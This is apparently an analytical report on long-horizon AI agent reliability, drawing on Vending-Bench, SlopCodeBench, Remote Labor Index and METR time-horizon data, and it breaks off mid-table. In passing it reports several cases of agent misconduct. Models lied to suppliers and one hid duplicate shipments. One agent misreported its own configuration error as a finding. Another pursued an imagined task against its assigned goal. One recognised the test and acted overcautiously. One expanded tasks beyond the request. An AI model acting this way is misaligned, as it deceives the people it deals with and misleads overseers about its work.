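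Over many runs, even a rare failure becomes likely. If each run independently has probability *p* of collapsing, the chance of at least one collapse in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a collapse rate of 1%, that comes to 63% over 100 runs.

The leading models have disastrous runs much less often than they did in 2025. It is hard to say exactly how rare these runs are now, because tests usually repeat a long run only five or six times.

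### Running a vending machine in 2025

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave nine language models $500 each and a simulated vending machine to run. Each model had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices, collect the cash and pay a $2 daily fee. A separate agent did the physical jobs, such as restocking the machine. Each of the model's tasks is easy, so the test mainly measured whether a model could keep doing them.

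A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. It ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (rolling truncation), but it could keep notes in a scratchpad and two databases. The score was the agent's net worth, counted as cash plus unsold stock at cost. The table shows some of the results from five runs per model and one run by a human.

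| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 0 |

Sonnet's average was more than two and a half times the human's score, yet in at least one run it sold nothing. Each of the nine models had at least one run that ended below the $500 it started with.

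### One collapse from beginning to end

Sonnet's shortest run went wrong when it misjudged whether a delivery had arrived. When an agent placed an order, it received an email with an expected arrival date. On that date, Sonnet assumed the goods had come, although they could arrive later in the day, and told the second agent to restock the machine. The second agent reported errors because there was nothing to stock. Checking again later would have solved the problem.

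Sonnet instead concluded that the system had failed. It also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the business. By message 193 it was emailing nonexistent executives about an imminent collapse, and at message 245 it announced that the business had closed. The simulation kept charging $2 a day, so Sonnet reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. It answered automatic reminders to continue its mission by saying that the business was dead and no mission could continue. Later replies included a mock criminal record and a notice that the business could not exist under the laws of physics. After hundreds more reminders, the run ended with an empty reply at message 1,076, about 18 simulated days after it began. By its own count, Sonnet had lost $24.

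Sonnet dropped the goal because it had misread its situation and wrongly concluded that the goal no longer existed, not because it had forgotten it. In Rahman and colleagues' terms, the error about the delivery was the root mistake, and the appeal to the FBI was a consequence.

The same misunderstanding about deliveries set off most of the collapses, though models reacted to it differently. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing the names of its tools instead of calling them. Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually demanded repayment within one second. In one of the few runs that recovered, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245, but more than 800 messages later it rechecked the date on an old email, worked out that the goods had arrived, and resumed selling.

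### Why a full window didn't explain the collapses

Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents stopped selling when their 30,000-token memory filled up. Across the nine models, they found only a weak correlation (0.17) between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped. On average, Sonnet's memory was full after 51 days and its sales stopped after 102. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days, although its memory took 111 days to fill. GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token memory than with a 10,000-token one.

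The paper concludes that the breakdowns did not come from memory limits. Its evidence is good against the idea that a model copes until its growing input confuses it, but weaker against the idea that the agent fails because truncation removes facts it needs. Once the window is full, rolling truncation continues for the rest of the run, so an agent can lose an important fact on day 90 as easily as on day 52. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one back, so its notes couldn't replace what it lost. Truncation may have contributed to some of the late collapses, but it can't explain those that came before the window was full.

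### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is longer and harsher. The agent again starts with $500 but must keep going for a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, which can't be compared with the net worth figures from 2025.

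The next table shows average final balances for agents playing alone. Most come from the leaderboard as of late September 2026 or from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The figures for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon come from a November report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Family | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.6: $8,018; 4.7: $10,937; 5: $11,182; 5.5: $9,235 |
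| Claude Fable | 5.1: $5,422; 5.2: $9,628 |
| GPT | 5.5: $7,524; 5.6 Sol: $9,619; 6 Astra: $15,515; 6 Sol: $14,428 |
| Grok | 4.3: $35; 4.5: $3,887; 4.6: $9,047; 4.7: $10,537 |
| GLM | 5.2: $8,314; 5.3: $8,164 |
| Gemini | 4 Carbon: $16,484 |

The best average on the leaderboard has risen by about $820 a month. But according to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times Gemini 4 Carbon's balance.

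Progress within a family has been uneven. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, and so did Fable 5, at every level of reasoning effort, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The drop so surprised the team that they first suspected a fault in their own benchmark, Petersson (2026) said in *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk that shares the paper's title. Petersson's explanation for Opus 4.8 is that Anthropic had removed a part of its training meant to develop business skills. Opus 5.5 then finished about $1,950 below Opus 5, but with six runs that gap could be chance.

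Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 but still ranked only twelfth. It identified the scenario as a test and recalled the original paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints as possible traps. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods. According to 新智元, Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the result. Fable 5.2's suspicion resembled Sonnet's in 2025, but Fable 5.2 kept trading and finished the year with an average of 19 times its starting money.

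Hard bargaining also raises the balance, whether or not it is honest, so the balance isn't a pure measure of coherence. Andon Labs caught GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 lying to suppliers. Grok wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location. Arena balances are not in the table because they depend on the rivals. Over four Arena games in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three earned less than they did alone, and Opus narrowly beat Grok, which had done better in the solo test.

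### What the averages reveal about the worst runs

For Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs publishes an average and a ± figure for each leading model, but not the lowest balances or the number of bankruptcies. It doesn't define the ± figure where it appears, but the figure still limits how bad the worst run could have been.

Opus 5 averaged $11,182 ± $2,094 over five runs. The ± allows for the worst possible run if it is a standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is. With five runs, no single run can then be more than four standard errors below the average, which is $2,806 for Opus 5, and a run can be that low only if the other four were all at $13,276. If the ± is a standard deviation or a 95% interval, the worst run must have been above $2,806.

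By the same calculation, the lowest floor among the rest of September's top ten is $2,140, for GPT-5.5. (If each model had six runs, as in Andon Labs' September post, the lowest would be $712, for Opus 5.) So none of these 50 runs can have gone bankrupt or ended below its starting money. But in 2025, three of the ten runs by the two best models, Sonnet and o3-mini, failed to increase their net worth. If both groups had the same true failure rate, all three failures among the 60 runs would fall in the 2025 group only about 0.4% of the time. The two groups used different models and different versions of the test, but the newer version is longer and in most ways harder.

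A run could still collapse late in the year without it showing in these figures. An agent that earned $8,000 by August and then started writing to the FBI instead of running its business would lose only the daily fee for the rest of the year, and would end with a respectable balance. Andon Labs reports that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in 2025 every leading model became much less active after about 120 days. This is reassuring, but it describes the models in general and doesn't give the number of runs that collapsed.

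Weaker models still fail outright. Grok 4.3 averaged $35, so unless a run ended in debt, none ended above $210 and every run lost more than half its money. The average doesn't show whether Grok 4.3 had a meltdown or just traded badly. Grok 4.6, two versions later, averaged $9,047.

Andon Labs does publish every result for a newer test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three models each started five online businesses of their own invention, with $1,000 per business and no human help, and ran them for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. All 15 businesses lost money.

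| Model | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 | $311 |

Fable lost less on average than Gemini, but it also had the worst single business, a service that printed funeral programmes. An owner who could afford to lose $400 but not $500 would have been safer with Gemini. Astra came first largely because it did little, spending only $65 per business on advertising and selling nothing. The losses are bad results rather than collapses, and three days is too short to test coherence.

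### How many runs would be enough?

A model with a true collapse rate of 45% would still complete five runs without a collapse about 5% of the time, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Five clean runs are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collapse rate of up to 45%, and more runs lower that limit only slowly.

| Runs without a collapse | Highest compatible collapse rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
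| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For larger numbers of runs, the limit is roughly three divided by the number. For the 50 runs by September's top ten, taken together, the limit for early bankruptcy is about 6%. But this treats ten different models as one, and a model that often went bankrupt would be unlikely to reach the top ten.

Showing that collapses are becoming rarer from one generation to the next takes even more runs, because both rates are uncertain. If an older model collapses in two of five runs and its successor in none of five, the difference could be chance. If the two models were equally reliable, both collapses would fall on the older one 22% of the time. With five runs each, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the older model collapsed at least four times and the newer one never did.

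The next table shows how many runs each model would need for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the collapse rate, using a standard test at the 5% level.

| Older model's rate | Newer model's rate | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | About 200 |
| 10% | 5% | About 435 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |

Proving that models are still improving gets harder as they get better, and it is expensive. A simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Andon Labs. At those prices, 435 runs would cost about $45,000 with Sol and $352,000 with Astra. A large developer could afford this, but none appears to have published such a test.

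### When the same tasks fail every time

These calculations assume that every run has the same chance of failing, but results from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, suggest that this is often wrong. METR gave GPT-5 repeated attempts at tasks near its time horizon, the length of task it completes about half the time. GPT-5 solved about a third of these tasks on every attempt, about a third on none, and the rest on only some attempts.

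A 1% failure rate could mean that every task has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, or that one task in 100 always fails. If an agent does a single job 100 times, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the first case. In the second case, it has a 1% chance of having a job that it fails every time. The second kind of failure is easier to find, because trying each job once exposes it. But an agent that runs a business for a year keeps meeting new situations, and nobody can test them all beforehand.

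Other evidence on consistency is mixed. Opus 4.7's times were steady across attempts in a robotics trial by Anthropic. But Sonnet 4.5's times varied threefold in the Pokémon tests by Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, and Liu and Han saw some outcomes change when they reran the same coding harness. None of these studies included enough long runs to measure a collapse rate of a few per cent.

Real deployments are even harder to learn from, since each happens only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 running a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, partly because it ordered too much. Results improved a little when GPT-5.5 took over, but the publicity around the opening had faded, so the two models faced different conditions.

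Petersson is trying to get around this by copying real situations into a simulation and replaying them. In one case, an AI radio host running on Gemini had played "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army, at a listener's request. Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Replaying one decision takes far less time than rerunning months of broadcasting, but a model that refuses all 25 times could still have a failure rate of 11%. The method also works only for dangerous moments that someone has already identified. Replaying Sonnet's late delivery thousands of times with a new model wouldn't reveal what else might set off a collapse in month eight.

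## Do the gains in games carry over to extended work?

Games and simulated shops give the agent a score, whereas a client who orders a floor plan or a program wants something usable. In tests of such work, agents complete far more freelance projects than they did in 2025, but they have improved only slowly at extending their own software over several rounds.

An agent could score higher on a long task by becoming more skilled, so that it does each step better, or more persistent, so that its later steps are as good as its earlier ones and it keeps pursuing the assigned goal. To measure persistence, a test has to compare early work with late work, or short tasks with long ones, and few tests of real work do this.

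### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether it is at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

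| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% |
| | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |

The July figures come from the newsletter Import AI (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2. The best result rose from about six projects to just under 100 in 13 months.

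Much of this rise probably reflects skill. In 2025, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some faults looked like forgetting, such as a house whose appearance changed between 3D views, but an image generator can produce mismatched views even if the agent remembers the house perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building or trying out a game.

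The hours a person needs are also a poor guide to how long an agent must keep working, because an agent may write a short program to produce what a person would draw by hand. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that agents could do a whole job.

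### Living with earlier decisions

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on programming problems in which each agent builds on its own earlier code. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. The agent must then add support for JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules throughout its first version will have to rewrite much of it.

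At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new specification and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The benchmark reports three solve rates:

- The core rate counts checkpoints where the program passes the tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows explicitly.
- The isolated rate counts checkpoints where it passes all the new tests, including those for unusual inputs and errors.
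- The strict rate also requires it to pass all the tests from earlier checkpoints.

Suppose the search tool handles JavaScript correctly but crashes on an empty file, a case that only a hidden test checks. The checkpoint then counts only towards the core rate. If the agent had handled the empty file but left an old bug in the Python search, the checkpoint would count towards the core and isolated rates but not the strict rate. One uncorrected mistake can therefore keep every later checkpoint from counting towards the strict rate.

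The results below come from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions.

| Model and reasoning effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, high | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
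| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |

Astra's strict rate corresponds to 32 checkpoints, Sol's to 28, and the older GPT-5.5's to 29. Astra is therefore barely ahead of Sol here, though it is far ahead on ARC-AGI-3. Claude models have improved more, from 18 checkpoints for Opus 4.5 to 28 for Opus 5.5. The leaderboard doesn't yet include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

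To calculate erosion, the benchmark first gives each function in the program a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function, which grows with every "if" and loop. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and five functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 100 in total. Erosion is 200/300, or 0.67.

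That is close to the agents' average of 0.68 in the study, compared with 0.34 for 473 human-written Python projects. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. Agents also wrote more redundant and duplicated lines than people did. Astra now scores below the human average on that measure, but the leaderboard doesn't list the prompt used in each run, and the prompt alone can make a large difference.

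### Forgetting or poor design?

Agents did badly on SlopCodeBench even at the start of a problem, before they had anything to forget, so the benchmark's withholding of the earlier conversation can't fully explain the low scores. Across the 15 models in the study, the programs at this stage passed the core tests 64.6% of the time but passed all the tests only about 26% of the time, based on the ratio Orlanski and colleagues give. The agents usually built the main feature and missed the unusual cases.

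By the end of a problem, the core rate had fallen to 35.5% and the isolated rate to roughly 7%. The agent may do worse partly because it no longer has the earlier specifications or its reasons for choosing a design, and has to infer both from the code. Later features may also be harder.

The tangled code is better evidence of poor judgement. In one problem, Opus 4.7 let the main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It wrote a nearly identical block of code for each of seven command-line options, when one shared function would have been enough. The repetition was in the file it was editing, so the model could have noticed it without remembering anything.

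Orlanski and colleagues also told agents to avoid bloated code. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Neither this prompt nor one that required a written plan slowed how fast code got worse on average. Cleaner code therefore did not make these programs more correct over three to eight checkpoints, though its benefits may take longer to appear. Rerunning the benchmark with the earlier conversations available would show how much the missing history matters, but the evidence so far suggests that the failures come mainly from design and incomplete checking.

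### Work that looks finished

Hidden tests catch faults that a quick look would miss, but when a person has to judge the work, the faults can take months to emerge. A March note from METR (2026) describes a researcher asking Opus 4.6 to build a simplified, text-only version of Slay the Spire. The harness compacted the history whenever it reached 48,000 tokens. The model wrote about 190,000 tokens, so the harness probably compacted the history several times.

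The game was mostly playable and cost about $20 to make. The researcher estimated that building a game of the same quality by hand would take two to eight weeks. Some faults were obvious from the start, including a confusing map and many missing events. In July, the researcher examined the game more closely and found more problems, most of which only an experienced player or a careful search would reveal. The researcher's general impression is that models' work often looks worse the longer one examines it, while first impressions of human work are more reliable.

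Compaction could have caused some of the omissions, but the agent had internet access and could have checked its game against the many online guides. A task with far less material had a similar result. In a test described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable but, even after two rounds of staff comments, had so many problems of style and accuracy that the researcher would rather have started again.

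Epoch AI has since turned this into a regular test of whether models can do its staff's work. The October round had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help. Graders then checked its work against the standards for employees.

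In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met 100% of them. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Its own results contained evidence of the mistake, so the problem was how it interpreted them. By contrast, Fable 5.1 became so reliable at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

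In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which may explain why they revised so little. The models in EBR-bench similarly kept playing the same deck.

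Weak judgement also limits longer research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a new way to train models and compared the result with a method from a recent human paper. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Users notice the same weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted and commonly expands the task beyond the request, which an agent can do even when it remembers its instructions.

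### A week in the AI Village

The AI Village gives several agents their own computers and a shared group chat, then sets them an open-ended goal. Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes a week in which seven agents had three hours a day for five days to complete as many games as they could, but won none.

OpenAI's o3 hardly played any games. It spent the week searching its Google Drive and browser history for a spreadsheet called the "environment matrix", which it believed it had worked on during an earlier break. The spreadsheet probably never existed. When the organisers told o3 on the first day to follow the assigned goal, it played one session of the number puzzle 2048, said it would keep playing, and immediately resumed its search.

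o3's notes contributed to this. When the new goal arrived, o3 wrote it down correctly but kept its old to-do items about the spreadsheet and later treated them as current. A note-keeping system can therefore fail by keeping too much. The notes weren't the only cause, because o3 often turned to spreadsheets and side jobs. In an earlier contest to run an online shop, it spent several days giving the other agents technical support that was largely made up before it opened its own shop.

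Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite problem. It often clicked in the wrong place and concluded that the software was broken. The organisers told it to assume the mistake was its own, and it played better while this instruction was at the top of its memory. But over many compressions and rewrites the instruction lost its meaning, and Gemini went back to reporting bugs everywhere. This is one of the clearest cases of an agent's notes losing a useful lesson. Storing the organisers' exact words where the model couldn't edit them could have prevented it.

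All seven models date from 2025, so the episode can't show whether newer ones would clear out an old to-do list. The investment test by Menon and colleagues suggests that some would cope better, since GPT-5.1 consistently recovered from another model's drift. But that test used a simulated fund with one stated goal, which is a much simpler setting than a computer full of old tasks.

### Working through the night

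Users do report that 2026 models can work alone for much longer. Silas Alberti is head of research at Cognition, which makes Devin, a coding agent that runs on models from Anthropic and others. He has tested nearly every Claude model in Devin. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), he recalls that earlier models drifted off task after a few minutes or perhaps an hour, and lost track if they had to weigh five ideas at once. He says Fable 5 worked for eight hours overnight and was still making progress in the morning.

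This is customer testimony on the vendor's own site, and Anthropic would be unlikely to publish a bad result. The post doesn't give the number of overnight sessions or how many failed. Alberti does describe specific changes. On a database migration, an earlier Opus model finished the job but introduced subtle bugs, while Fable 5 first listed the conditions it had to preserve and then kept to them. When investigating faults, earlier models tended to report the first plausible cause and stop, whereas Fable 5 found the underlying cause and listed what was still uncertain.

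Another user, Jozefiak (2026), dates the change earlier. *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* describes trying Opus 4.6 and then starting to build an agent that works overnight. It credits Fable 5 with finding the right information in a large context and needing fewer corrections. The two accounts may describe different things, because an agent can work all night on a series of short jobs without ever sustaining one long task.

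A stronger model may also finish a task before it has to stay on track for long. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore had less time to lose track of what it was doing.

The overnight sessions are the best evidence that persistence at work has improved, but greater skill could also explain them. The formula from Sinha and colleagues implies that a small gain in accuracy per step lets an agent work much longer, even if its memory is no better. Fable 5's careful handling of the migration fits this explanation. So do the gains on the Remote Labor Index and OSWorld, since neither test compares an agent's early work with its late work. SlopCodeBench makes that comparison, and the newest models it lists have gained little on it.

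## Does growth in time horizons predict agents that persist across many sessions?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task agents can handle. It is the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. At 50% success, it rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. If that growth continues, it will reach a full working month fairly soon. But the time horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent can finish a difficult task without ever having to resume it from notes.

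### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR first times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, giving them the same instructions as the agents. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* adds that METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task's length is two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4.

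An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and a program scores the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the next step is to fit a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, and *p* is the agent's chance of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

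*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR originally put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. These two points imply a β of about 0.56, so the odds of success fall by 43% each time task length doubles. GPT-5 would therefore have about a 36% chance of completing a task of four and a half hours and a 24% chance of completing one of nine hours.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

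### The estimates and their limits

The table gives 50% time horizons, with 95% confidence intervals, from METR's 2026 revision of its tasks. The Opus 4.6 figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
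| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6 for the same model, mostly because METR had changed the tasks. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The forum user tdko reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of some recent models, including Opus 4.6 (previously 14.5 hours), by 10–20% and slightly raised their 80% horizons. The table's figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

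The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For the revision, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131. For models since 2024, it was 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of tasks.

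When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The leading models had solved most of the tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest and estimated the lengths of the other 26.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting people who failed a task, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

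METR has changed its approach since the summer. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

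### From 16 hours to a working month

Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the most that the older tasks could measure reliably, and that a working month is 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12). The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | About 22 months |
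| 131 days | Since 2023 | About 14½ months |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | About 10 months |

If a model reached a time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, the horizon would reach a month in July 2027 if it doubled every 131 days, and in early 2028 if it doubled every 196 days. In the slowest case, using METR's rounded figure of seven months per doubling, it would take two years.

The estimated wait depends heavily on the starting point. At the 131-day rate, it is about 21 months from the low end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 and under six months from the high end.

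The calculation also assumes steady exponential growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, but predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speed to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which can't continue once such training uses a sizable share of all computing.

Difficulty may also increase at a different rate for tasks longer than those tested so far. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length overall but hardly changed between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both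 are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same trend. Difficulty could rise unusually slowly beyond the current range, which would make the time horizon grow rapidly, or unusually quickly, which would slow the horizon's growth.

A 50% horizon of a month means the agent fails half of its month-long tasks. If the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons stayed the same as it was for GPT-5, reaching a month at 80% success would take another two and a half doublings, or about 11 months at the 131-day rate.

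### A half-life for agents

Since METR doesn't measure very high success rates, anyone who needs them has to assume some shape for the curve. The simplest proposal comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. The probability of completing a task of length *t* is then

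S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where *T* is the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, so *T* is the agent's half-life. In the version of the essay on the website of Forethought, a research organisation, Ord gives a possible reason for the pattern, the same one that underlies Sinha and colleagues' formula: any one of a task's steps could end the attempt. Under this model, an agent that has survived ten hours is no more and no less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

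To find the length of task that an agent completes with success rate *q*, rearrange the formula:

t = T × log₂(1/q)

An agent with a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours (16 × 0.322) and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes (16 × 0.0145 hours). If the limit were one failure in 100, it would therefore be too unreliable to leave alone with a half-hour task.

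METR's 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts. For GPT-5, the formula turns 2 hours 17 minutes into 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25. For o3, it turns 1 hour 32 minutes into 30 minutes, against METR's 20. METR reads its 80% horizons off a fitted curve too, and its later correction narrowed the gap for some models. But Ord has since concluded that the constant rate was wrong. In a February 2026 essay, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one number, *k*, to the formula:

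S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If *k* is 1, this is the original half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. The next table applies all three values to a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| | Constant risk (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Human value (k = 0.37) |
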